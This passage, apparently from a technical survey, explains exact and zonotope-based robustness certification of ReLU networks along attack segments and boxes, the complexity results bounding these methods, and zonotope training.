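They also measured the error that sampling introduces into integrated gradients. This method attributes a prediction to individual pixels by averaging the gradient along the line from a baseline, here an all-black image, to the input. Because the gradient is constant on each of ExactLine's pieces, a finite sum gives the integral exactly. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the usual sampled version had mean relative errors between 24% and 45%.

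All these computations ran on CPUs, without a GPU. ExactLine often needed only seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units. Networks built for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, took over an hour because of their very large max-pooling layers. For these networks, storing the neuron values at thousands of breakpoints often took hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the program cuts the segment into shorter ones. For a clipped path, or a separate segment per rival class, the method runs once per straight stretch, and the total running time is the sum of the times for each run.

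Sotoudeh and Thakur proposed extending the method to higher-dimensional regions, and their later tool SyReNN does this for flat two-dimensional regions. On a polygon, a neuron's zero set is a line that cuts the polygon in two, so each layer divides the region into smaller polygons instead of shorter intervals. The margin is lowest at a corner of one of these polygons. Such a region could contain both the attack segment and a second direction, such as the FGSM direction for a different loss.

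### Rounding error

ExactLine is exact in exact arithmetic, but its implementation uses floating point, so the computed breakpoints are slightly off. Sotoudeh and Thakur found these errors small in practice. They also consider them easier to interpret than the errors in Reluplex, an early exact verifier for full-dimensional regions, where rounding affects the internal steps of a linear-programming solver.

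Such an error can invalidate a certificate when the lowest computed margin is small. Suppose the margin has a V-shaped minimum with slopes −1,000 and 1,000 in t, and the computed breakpoint is off by 10⁻⁷. The margin at the computed point is then 10⁻⁴ above the true minimum. This is harmless if the lowest computed margin is 0.2, but it invalidates the certificate if that margin is 0.00005. Rounding can also hide a breakpoint completely, but only when a neuron's value at one end of a piece is so close to zero that its computed sign is wrong. The resulting error therefore starts out tiny, although later layers can magnify it.

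One remedy is to certify the segment only if its lowest margin exceeds a proven bound on the accumulated rounding error. Another is to compute with exact fractions. Floating-point weights are already fractions, and crossing ratios are quotients of such numbers, so this gives the true breakpoints. However, the numerators and denominators grow longer with every layer.

Even then, the deployed network rounds its arithmetic. A computer also rounds each coordinate of x + t·ε·s separately, so the input an attacker submits can lie slightly off the segment.

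### How many pieces a segment can have

ExactLine's cost depends mainly on the number of pieces. Let n be the number of neurons in each ReLU layer and h the number of ReLU layers. Each neuron adds at most one breakpoint to each piece, so one layer turns a piece into at most n + 1 pieces, and h layers produce at most (n + 1)ʰ. For fixed h, this bound is a polynomial in n of order nʰ, and it doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Sotoudeh and Thakur compare this with an earlier exact method that runs through all 2ⁿ on–off patterns of a layer, whatever the input region.

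With 100 neurons in each of three layers, the bound is 1,030,301 pieces. Actual networks usually stay far below it, because most neurons never cross zero on a given segment. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), proved that in randomly initialised networks the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the total number of neurons. In their experiments, trained networks also stayed far below the exponential limit. For the three-layer example, linear growth would mean hundreds or thousands of pieces.

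In the integrated-gradients experiment, the line from the black image to a test image was divided into about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces on average for the three CIFAR-10 networks, excluding some outliers. Those lines are much longer than an attack segment at ε = 8/255, although FGSM directions in normally trained networks tend to cross more pieces per unit of length than random directions do.

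A deep network can nevertheless come close to the worst case with very few neurons. The function

T(t) = 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1, and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying T to its own output gives two such teeth, then four, then eight. After h applications there are 2ʰ pieces, so 20 layers with 40 neurons in total produce 1,048,576 of them. The polynomial bound does not rule this out, since its exponent is the number of layers.

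### Why a box is harder

Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but finding one in a box, or proving that none exists, is hard in the worst case. Early hardness proofs needed networks with many outputs or with no limit on their depth. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. The result applies to any input region that contains a full-dimensional ball, however small, so shrinking ε does not remove the worst case. A segment in two or more dimensions contains no such ball, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

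The difficulty comes from combinations of inputs. In 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of logic, the input is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns such a list into a network with four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and a negated variable has the value 1 − xᵢ. A clause whose three terms have the values u, v and w contributes

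(2/3)·[ReLU(u − 1/2) + ReLU(v − 1/2) + ReLU(w − 1/2)] − ReLU((u + v + w)/3 − 1/3).

If exactly k of the terms are true, the first part equals k/3, and the last ReLU subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1. A satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the total, so the maximum over the whole box is one third of the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy.

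To turn this into a certification problem, we define the margin for a formula with m clauses as m/3 − 1/6 minus the total. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the margin falls to −1/6 somewhere in the box, and otherwise it never drops below 1/6. An exact verifier for boxes would therefore solve 3-SAT.

The attack segment for the same kind of network is easy to certify, but the result can be uninformative about the rest of the box. For example, with the single clause "A or B or C", FGSM starts from the centre of the box, where every input is 1/2. The first three ReLUs have input zero at this point, and standard software gives them slope zero. Only the subtracted ReLU has a gradient, and it sends the attack towards (0, 0, 0), where all three variables are false. The margin falls from 1/3 to 1/6 along the segment, so the segment is safe, but the margin is −1/6 at (1, 1, 1), which is in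 the same box.

Soltanalian's main result is that such networks can remain hard even when a little random noise disrupts the precise alignment of their weights. By contrast, similar noise makes linear programs that defeat the simplex method easy to solve. The proof starts from a version of 3-SAT in which either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or none satisfies more than nine tenths of them. Telling these cases apart is still NP-hard. The network's maximum is 20m/60 in the first case and at most 18m/60 in the second, so a threshold of 19m/60 leaves a gap of at least m/60 on either side.

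Soltanalian then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The expected shift in the output is at most about 0.009m, smaller than the gap of about 0.017m, and the probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that ran in polynomial expected time on every network after such noise would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which researchers widely believe to be impossible.

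The theorem is about worst-case networks with added noise, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard. The theorem also does not affect segments, because the networks in the proof have one hidden layer. The number of pieces on any segment is therefore at most the number of hidden neurons plus one, with or without noise.

### Dimension and depth

Segments and boxes are both zonotopes. A zonotope with k generators is the image of a k-dimensional box under an affine map from coefficients to inputs, which can be merged into the network's first layer. Certifying the zonotope is therefore the same as certifying a network with k inputs on a box. The dimension d that matters for exact certification is the number of generators, which is 1 for an attack segment and 784 for the full ball around an MNIST image.

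Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse how the cost grows with the dimension d and with depth. The direct method extends ExactLine's idea to more dimensions. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off across a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the region into cells. Inside each cell, the next layer's neurons are affine before activation, so they cut the cell again. After the last hidden layer, a linear program finds the lowest margin in each cell. With h hidden layers of width n, this takes time of order nʰᵈ, times a polynomial in the size of the network's description. On a segment, d = 1 and the leading factor is nʰ.

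A layer of 100 neurons cuts a line into at most 101 pieces, a plane into at most 5,051 and three-dimensional space into at most 166,751. In 100 or more dimensions, all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) on–off patterns are possible. Adding a second or third generator to an attack segment may therefore be computationally feasible, but adding one per pixel is not.

A better algorithm might keep d out of the exponent of n. Its running time would be some function of d alone, such as 2ᵈ, times a fixed power of the input size. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard, in this sense, as finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, and few researchers expect it to be fixed-parameter tractable. Researchers believe the classes above W[1], which are W[2], W[3] and so on, to be harder still. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether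 a network with h hidden layers has a positive output anywhere is W[h]-hard in the input dimension, so each added layer raises the level of hardness by one.

For one hidden layer, the proof encodes a graph problem in a network. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the task is to find one node of each colour such that every pair is connected. The network has one input per colour, and every node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. Suppose the red nodes are 1 and 2, the blue nodes are 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 8. The network adds a narrow spike of height 1 wherever the red input equals a red node's number, and does the same for blue. It adds another spike wherever the two inputs sum to 10, the edge's number. The output is 3 at (2, 8) but only 2 at (1, 8), because the inputs there sum to 9 and no edge has that number.

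With k colours, the output reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the graph contains the desired group, and otherwise falls short by at least 1. The number of inputs equals the size of the group, which ties the difficulty to the dimension. Each hidden neuron has only a few nonzero weights of moderate size, so the worst case remains even for sparse networks. Froese and colleagues show that, for networks of any fixed depth with at least one hidden layer, even estimating the maximum over a polyhedron to within any constant factor is W[h]-hard in d.

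The same difficulty affects gradient-based certificates. The previous section used G, the largest value of ‖∇m‖₁ in the ball. Its counterpart over the whole input space is the Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ distance, the most the output can change per unit of distance. Computing this constant is NP-hard and W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer, but on a segment, ExactLine's pieces give the steepest slope directly.

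### When a segment becomes hard

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has a positive output anywhere is NP-hard even when the network takes a single number as input, if the number of layers can grow. They start from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with v variables can be satisfied by setting exactly k of them to true. They number the variables from 0 to v − 1 and encode the k choices as the base-v digits of one whole number, which is the network's input. With ten variables, choosing numbers 3 and 7 could give the input 37. The first k layers extract the digits one at a time, using steep ramps that act as steps, and the remaining layers evaluate the formula.

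This theorem allows inputs from the entire real line, but it also holds on a bounded segment. If the formula has a solution, some integer between 0 and vᵏ − 1 encodes it. If it has none, the output is not positive anywhere. Restricting the input to [0, vᵏ] therefore leaves the answer unchanged, and rescaling that interval to [0, 1] changes only some first-layer weights. Those weights have about k log v digits, few enough to keep the reduction polynomial. So finding an unsafe point on a segment is NP-hard for ReLU networks of unlimited depth.

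This doesn't contradict ExactLine's polynomial bound, which assumes a fixed number of layers. The sawtooth network already showed that ExactLine can need exponential time on deep networks. NP-hardness is a stronger limitation because it means no algorithm for segments can run in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. Even with one input, the problem is W[t]-hard in the number of layers for every t, so it is unlikely that any algorithm runs in time polynomial in the network's size with an exponent that doesn't depend on depth.

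### Zonotope containment

Zonotopes also turn up in these proofs as descriptions of a network's weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, no constants, and output weights of +1 and −1:

g(x) = sum of ReLU(p·x) over the positive neurons − sum of ReLU(q·x) over the negative neurons.

ReLU(p·x) is the largest value of y·x for y on the segment from 0 to p. Adding these segments gives one zonotope, P, for the positive neurons and another, Q, for the negative ones. Then g(x) equals the largest value of y·x on P minus the largest value on Q, so g is never positive exactly when P lies inside Q.

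Let Q be the unit square generated by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The segment P from the origin to (1, 1) lies inside Q, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) never exceeds ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). If P instead ends at (2, 1), it extends past the right side of the square, and at the input (1, 0), ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) exceeds ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) by g = 2 − 1 = 1.

Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-complete, so a proof of non-containment is easy to check, but finding one can be as hard as any problem in NP. Froese and colleagues show that non-containment is also W[1]-hard in the dimension d. Listing the corners of the inner zonotope and testing each one takes time of order nᵈ⁻¹, where n is now the number of generators, times a polynomial in the input size. These hardness results apply only when the outer set is a zonotope given by its generators. A margin check only tests whether a zonotope lies on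 one side of a plane, which takes a single sum over its generators.

### The refuted hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also concluded that enumeration is essentially optimal, arguing that for a fixed number of layers, every algorithm's exponent must grow at least linearly in d. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time at least 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis less than two months after the current version of their paper, which is dated 3 September 2026.

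OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) had ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes ETH. Both results have formal proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists results that had relied on the hypothesis. One is that finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph requires a running time with an exponent proportional to k. Froese and colleagues based their bound for a single hidden layer on the coloured-node version of this result. Fortnow also points out that the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false, so enumeration may still be optimal, but that argument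 for its optimality no longer holds.

Proofs of NP-hardness and W-hardness translate one problem into another without using ETH, so refuting ETH does not invalidate them. Their implications for running times still depend on other assumptions. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, and W[1]-hardness rules out a fixed-parameter algorithm only if W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. ETH implies both assumptions, so refuting it removes that support for them but contradicts neither.

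| Result | Assumption behind the running-time conclusion | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a box is coNP-hard with one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Certifying a segment is coNP-hard at unlimited depth | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Noise in the weights does not make every box easy | NP is not contained in BPP (fast randomised algorithms) | Stands |
| Finding a positive output is W[h]-hard in d | W[1] problems are not all fixed-parameter tractable | Stands, but ETH no longer supports the assumption |
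| Zonotope non-containment is W[1]-hard in d | The same | The same |
| The exponent must grow in proportion to d at fixed depth | ETH | Unsupported, not disproved |
| The exponent must grow in proportion to depth for one input | ETH | Unsupported, not disproved |
| The exponent for zonotope containment must grow in proportion to d | ETH | Unsupported, not disproved |

The upper bounds still hold, so ExactLine's cost remains polynomial at fixed depth. The new 3-SAT algorithm also does not lead directly to a faster verifier. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a neural network would also add variables, for the binary digits of its neuron values.

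The algorithm does not speed up 3-SAT itself at any practical size either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the stated running time tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

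## Zonotopes: from one segment towards the full ball

ExactLine tracks every bend that a network puts into a segment, and the number of bends can grow very quickly as the region gains dimensions or the network gains layers. Zonotope methods instead push the whole region through the network in one pass, which takes polynomial time for a segment, a box or anything in between. However, the pass encloses the true outputs in a larger set wherever a neuron can be either on or off.

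### How a zonotope passes through a network

An affine layer that multiplies by W and adds b maps a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, g_k exactly to one with centre Wc + b and generators Wg₁, …, Wg_k. The range of any neuron is its entry in the centre, plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the generators. Neurons share the same generator coefficients, so the zonotope captures whether two of them rise together or one rises as the other falls, which intervals do not.

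Suppose a neuron's input x ranges from l to u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most 0, the output is zero. Both cases are exact. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU bends the set, and no zonotope can represent the result exactly. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2* (2018), handled this case by cutting the zonotope in two at x = 0, processing each part and enclosing both results in a new zonotope, which was slow and imprecise. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), introduced a direct formula in their verifier DeepZ:

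y = λx + μ + μb, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here b is a new coefficient between −1 and 1, so each sign-changing neuron adds one generator. The formula places the output between two lines of slope λ. The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper one joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u).

Any slope λ between 0 and 1 would give a valid pair of parallel lines. The area between them is (1 − λ)u(u − l) for λ up to u/(u − l), and λ(−l)(u − l) beyond that. The area shrinks and then grows as λ increases, so DeepZ uses λ = u/(u − l), where it is smallest. Minimising the volume of the whole zonotope would take too much computation, but minimising the area for one neuron does not guarantee the best bound on the margin.

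A zonotope gives a tighter bound than intervals on the two-input network from the first section. On the unit square, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. The zonotope's upper bound on the output is 2.5, compared with 3 from IBP and a true maximum of 2. (Athavale and colleagues also get 3 with a zonotope, because their new generator is twice as long as the formula requires.) With the margin defined as 2.5 minus the output, the zonotope's lower bound on the margin is 0, which just fails to certify the square.

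DeepZ rounds its coefficients outwards to allow for floating-point error. Szász and colleagues still conclude that zonotope verifiers are not sound in general for networks as deployed, and that guaranteeing soundness would probably take too much computation to be practical.

### One segment and several bounds

Let s run from 0 to 1 along a segment on which the margin is

m = 1 − 1.8s + 2.4·ReLU(s − 0.5).

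It falls from 1 to 0.1 at s = 0.5 and then climbs to 0.4, so the segment is safe.

IBP bounds the ReLU's output between 0 and 0.5, then combines s = 1 with an output of 0, which gives a lower bound of −0.8.

For the zonotope, write s = 0.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1. The ReLU's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.125, and its output becomes 0.25a + 0.125 + 0.125b. Substituting gives

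m = 0.4 − 0.3a + 0.3b,

whose minimum is −0.2. This bound occurs at s = 1 with the ReLU's output at 0.25, when it is really 0.5. The zonotope has registered that the output rises with s, but not by enough.

Splitting the segment at its breakpoint gives two halves, each with its own coefficient a. On the left half the neuron is off, and the margin is 0.55 − 0.45a, with a minimum of 0.1. On the right half the neuron is on, and the margin is 0.25 + 0.15a, also with a minimum of 0.1. Splitting does not help IBP, which still combines s = 1 with an output of 0 on the right half.

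| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.8 |
| Intervals, split at s = 0.5 | −0.8 |
| One zonotope, DeepZ slope of 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Two zonotopes, split at s = 0.5 | 0.1 |
| One zonotope, slope of 0.75 | 0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.1 |

The slope of 0.75 works because 2.4 × 0.75 = 1.8, so the ReLU's lower line cancels the falling term. This slope encloses a larger area than DeepZ's but gives a better bound on this margin.

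A zonotope gives the exact minimum margin whenever no neuron changes sign on the region, because the network is affine there. The computed ranges show whether this holds, because they are exact until the first neuron that changes sign. On a segment, no neuron changes sign between two neighbouring breakpoints, so running one zonotope per piece gives the same answer as ExactLine.

A certificate may not need a split at exactly the right place. In the example, splitting at s = 0.4 gives a lower bound of 0.08, which is enough, but splitting at 0.6 gives −0.04, which is too low.

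### When intervals do better

A DeepZ zonotope can be looser than intervals because its lower line drops below zero for negative inputs. The zonotope therefore includes outputs down to ul/(u − l), although a ReLU's output is never negative.

A zonotope can fail to certify a segment that IBP certifies with less computation. This happens for the two-layer network in the previous section when the margin is 0.2 + 6c. One zonotope over the whole segment bounds the input of c's ReLU between −0.225 and 0.15, and c itself between −0.09 and 0.15, which gives a lower bound of −0.34 on the margin. When the margin is 0.5 − c, which IBP could not certify, the zonotope gives the true minimum of 0.35. A verifier can run both methods and keep the better bound for each neuron.

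*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) found both outcomes in recurrent models, which process a text one token at a time. In models with gated cells, the median radius that boxes could certify fell within 16 steps to about a ten-thousandth of its value for an adjacent token. From 128 steps on, boxes certified nothing. Zonotopes remained accurate to first order at every distance, although each bound took as much computation as 34 to 110 box evaluations. On S4D-type models, however, the zonotope's radius at 512 steps was more than 1% smaller than the box's on roughly half to three quarters of the documents.

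### Adding generators to the attack segment

Adding generators in other directions would thicken the attack segment into a zonotope. A zonotope lies inside the ball only if, in every coordinate, the distance from x to its centre plus the sum of the generators' absolute entries is at most ε. The attack segment already reaches this limit, with ε/2 from its centre and ε/2 from its generator, so any extra generator takes the region outside the ball unless the original one is shortened.

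Splitting the existing generator into k generators, one for each group in a partition of the pixels, avoids this problem. Each generator equals (ε/2)·s on its own group and zero elsewhere. With k = 1, the zonotope is the attack segment. With k = 2, it is a rectangle whose corners are x, the FGSM endpoint and two images in which only one group of pixels has changed. With one group per pixel, it is a box with x and the FGSM endpoint at opposite corners.

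A certificate on this one-sided box covers every attack that moves each pixel by between 0 and ε in FGSM's direction. That includes a step along the raw gradient, provided no pixel changes by more than ε. But the box is only half as wide as the ball in each coordinate, so for MNIST it fills 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the ball's volume. Moving the centre to x and doubling every generator gives the full ball.

Example A, the classifier that is safe along its attack segment but not at the corner (1, −1), shows what happens as the region grows.

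| Region | Generators | True minimum | Zonotope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack segment | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| Box between x and the endpoint | 2 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full ball | 2 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.9 |

Intervals give the same bound for the first two regions because they replace the attack segment with the smallest box around it, which is the one-sided box. IBP therefore cannot certify an attack segment without certifying this whole box. The zonotope preserves the relation between the two coordinates, so x₁ − x₂ stays at zero on the segment and the harmful neuron stays off. Its bounds are exact in all three rows because this network has only one ReLU and the margin is lowest at a corner where the ReLU's upper line is exact. Zonotope bounds are rarely exact for deeper networks.

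Starting with more generators adds far less computation here than in exact certification. Koller and colleagues show that the time for one pass is at most proportional to the number of generators times the number of layers times the square of the widest layer's size. The number of generators is at most the number of inputs plus the number of neurons. If 300 neurons change sign, a pass that starts from a segment ends with 301 generators, and one that starts from a full MNIST ball ends with 1,084.

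The greater loss is in precision, because a larger region makes more neurons change sign and widens the gap between the lines at each one. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 MNIST test images, using a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden units that had been through certified training. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3, the share of images DeepZ certified fell from 97% to 79% and then 37%, and the average time rose from 5 to 7 and then 17 seconds. Part of the fall may reflect real vulnerability rather than lost precision. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ certified 97% of the images at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average.

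Errors also accumulate with depth, because each enclosure feeds into the next. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) tested this by repeatedly feeding a network's output zonotope back into the network, as when predicting a system over time. With three layers, all the enclosures stayed finite. With eight layers, their median size passed 10⁶ after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30. The procedure also merged generators after every step to limit their number, which adds further error. An image classifier runs only once per input, so this test is much harsher than certifying a segment.

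### Why convex enclosures fail on curved sets of images

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, compared zonotopes with exact methods on segments, though not on attack segments. They used autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. The segment between the latent vectors of two faces decodes into a gradual change from one face to the other. They wanted to know whether a second network, which detects attributes such as baldness, gives the same answer for every image along the segment.

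The decoder bends the straight segment of inputs into a curve of images. A zonotope is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any convex set that contains the curve must therefore contain the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images. For a head turned left and the same head turned right, this average is a double exposure that the decoder never produces. If the detector gets the double exposure wrong, no convex enclosure of the decoder's outputs can give a certificate.

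For example, suppose a decoder has two output pixels, p and q, and its curve runs from (1, 0) straight up to (1, 1) and then left to (0, 1). Suppose also that the detector's margin is max(p, q) − 0.75. At least one pixel equals 1 everywhere on the curve, so the margin is 0.25 along the whole curve. At the average of the end images, (0.5, 0.5), the margin is −0.25. Two segments describe the curve exactly and give a certificate, but any convex set that contains the curve also contains (0.5, 0.5), where the detector fails.

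An attack segment doesn't have this problem in pixel space, because it is straight there and the average of its two ends is its midpoint. The problem can arise in the hidden layers, where the segment bends. At the last hidden layer, a convex enclosure is harmless if it is tight, because each of the correct class's leads is an affine function of that layer's output, so the lowest lead on the smallest convex set around the curve is also the lowest on the curve itself. Earlier enclosures can do more damage, because later ReLUs also act on the points they add.

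ApproxLine, Mirman and colleagues' method, keeps a list of segments and boxes. It splits segments at their breakpoints, as ExactLine does, and passes boxes through the network with interval arithmetic. When a chain has more than 1,000 points, ApproxLine replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with a single box before the next convolutional layer. The union of these segments and boxes need not be convex, so it can follow a curve around a bad region. The method is exact if it uses no boxes, and it becomes IBP if it turns the input segment into a box at the start.

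ApproxLine can also bound the share of a segment on which the detector gives the right answer. Each piece or box carries a weight equal to the share of the original segment it represents. The total weight of the parts that are certainly right is a lower bound, and adding the weights of the uncertain boxes to that total gives an upper bound. For an attack segment, this share could be reported as a score alongside the yes-or-no certificate. Example B fails for t between 0.5 and 0.9, so its score would be 60%.

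The main experiment used 100 pairs of celebrity photographs from CelebA, a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a detector with 24,676. Each method had 60 seconds per pair on a GPU with 12 GB of memory, and a timeout or memory failure counted as the uninformative bounds 0 and 1. ApproxLine's bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average and took under 30 seconds to compute. The exact method often ran out of memory. Sampling often ran out of time before matching that precision, and its bounds would have held only with 99.99% confidence. A zonotope method that ran on the same GPU was the fastest but proved nothing.

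More precise zonotope methods needed too much memory for these networks, so Mirman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST. Neither the standard zonotope analysis nor DeepZono, which uses DeepZ's enclosures, could prove anything for any of the 100 pairs. The exact method succeeded on all of them but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The MNIST networks had almost as many neurons as the CelebA ones, so the exact method probably ran out of memory on CelebA because of the number of pieces rather than the size of the networks.

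In another test, moving along the segment added a moustache to a face, and ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes stayed correct throughout. The detector's "no beard" output was correct for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues published the method as GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021).

### Tighter bounds from zonotopes

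Gehr and colleagues had already used sets of zonotopes in their 2018 verifier, which kept some of the parts separate after a ReLU split a zonotope in two. They tested it on regions in which bright pixels of an image could become brighter. For an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the verifier proved 11 of 60 properties with boxes and 43 with single zonotopes. With sets of up to 64 zonotopes, it proved more at each of the four brightness levels where single zonotopes had left some properties unproved.

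*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) improves the bounds without splitting the input. Its method, ZonoDual, gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the neuron values they share and adds a penalty to the margin for any disagreement between the copies. For any choice of penalty coefficients, the minimum of this sum is a lower bound on the true margin, so the method can adjust the coefficients to raise the bound and stop at any time. ZonoDual confines each layer's values to a zonotope, which rules out combinations of neuron values allowed by the boxes that earlier methods of this kind used.

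Finding the lowest total over a zonotope is as hard as certifying a network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard. ZonoDual therefore groups the neurons in pairs. A two-dimensional zonotope with m generators has at most 2m corners, and the minimum lies at a corner, at a point where the zonotope crosses an axis, or at the origin. The method can check all these points quickly. It then merges pairs into larger groups, mostly in the last layers, and passes them to an exact solver.

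On a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.12, ZonoDual certified 52.6% of the images, compared with 16.6% for BDD+, an earlier method that uses boxes and Lagrange multipliers. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons at ε = 0.026, ZonoDual certified 28.5% and BDD+ certified 19.8%. β-CROWN, which combines fast linear bounds with repeated splitting, certified 72.7% on the convolutional network and 69.9% on the other. On the convolutional network, it took 7 seconds per image, compared with 38 for ZonoDual. ZonoDual did no splitting in this comparison, and Jordan and colleagues doubt that adding it would be enough to beat β-CROWN.

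*Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses the generators to make splitting more efficient. Because inputs and outputs share coefficients, a limit on the outputs also limits the inputs. In the earlier example with m = 0.4 − 0.3a + 0.3b, the margin can be zero or negative only if a − b is at least 4/3. Since b is at least −1, a must be at least 1/3, which means s is at least 2/3. Only the last third of the segment needs checking. The neuron is always on there, so a new zonotope gives the exact minimum, 0.2, and completes the certificate without a split. *Out of the Shadows* repeats this narrowing of the inputs inside a splitting algorithm. The algorithm needed significantly fewer splits and was competitive with the top five tools from the latest verification competition.

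Athavale and colleagues extend zonotopes to pairs of inputs. They track both inputs and their difference, with shared coefficients, to prove that two similar inputs anywhere in the input space get the same answer when the network is confident about both. Earlier tools for this kind of global robustness handled about 15 ReLUs, while theirs handled networks up to 500 ReLUs wide. Those networks are still much smaller than the ones DeepZ can certify around single images.

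### Training with zonotopes

Training can make a network easier to certify by keeping its output zonotopes small. In the 2025 version of their paper, Koller and colleagues pass a zonotope through the network for each training example and minimise

(1 − τ) × (loss at the centre of the output zonotope) + (τ/ε) × (size of the output zonotope).

The size is the square root of the sum of all squared generator entries, divided by the number of outputs. Its gradient pulls each point of the zonotope towards the centre. The weight τ balances accuracy against size.

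They compared this set-based training with three alternatives: TRADES, which trains on adversarial examples; IBP training, which minimises the worst loss that interval bounds allow; and SABR, which does the same with smaller boxes placed near adversarial examples. The table gives the percentage of test images that a single zonotope could certify on the full ℓ∞ ball, averaged over the best three of five runs.

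| Training method | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | SVHN, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IBP | 95.6 | 46.9 | 36.8 | 2.9 |
| SABR | 92.8 | 12.6 | 40.0 | 3.7 |
| Set-based | 95.9 | 39.6 | 37.8 | 0.02 |

On MNIST, the verifier certified no images for TRADES, although 98.4% withstood PGD, because the output zonotopes were too loose, at about 150 times the size of those from set-based training. The zeros for TRADES therefore do not mean that its networks were vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, set-based training was more accurate than IBP and SABR both on clean images (63.9%, against 46.5% and 54.2%) and under PGD (55.2%, against 42.1% and 48.0%). It had no consistent advantage in certified accuracy, and on TinyImageNet it failed almost completely. A stronger verifier could change the ranking, since all these figures depend on one quick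 pass per image.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a similar approach in control to train and verify a network that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

### The attack direction as a generator

Gehr and colleagues defined a "line" region that starts at x and follows the FGSM direction, passed it through the network as a zonotope with that direction as its only generator, and searched for the greatest length they could certify. For one handwritten 0, they proved that FGSM fails at every ε up to 0.3 against a network trained with PGD. An undefended network classified the FGSM version at ε = 0.3 as a 9. The certified length is only a lower bound on how far the network is safe in that direction, whereas ExactLine would give the exact distance.

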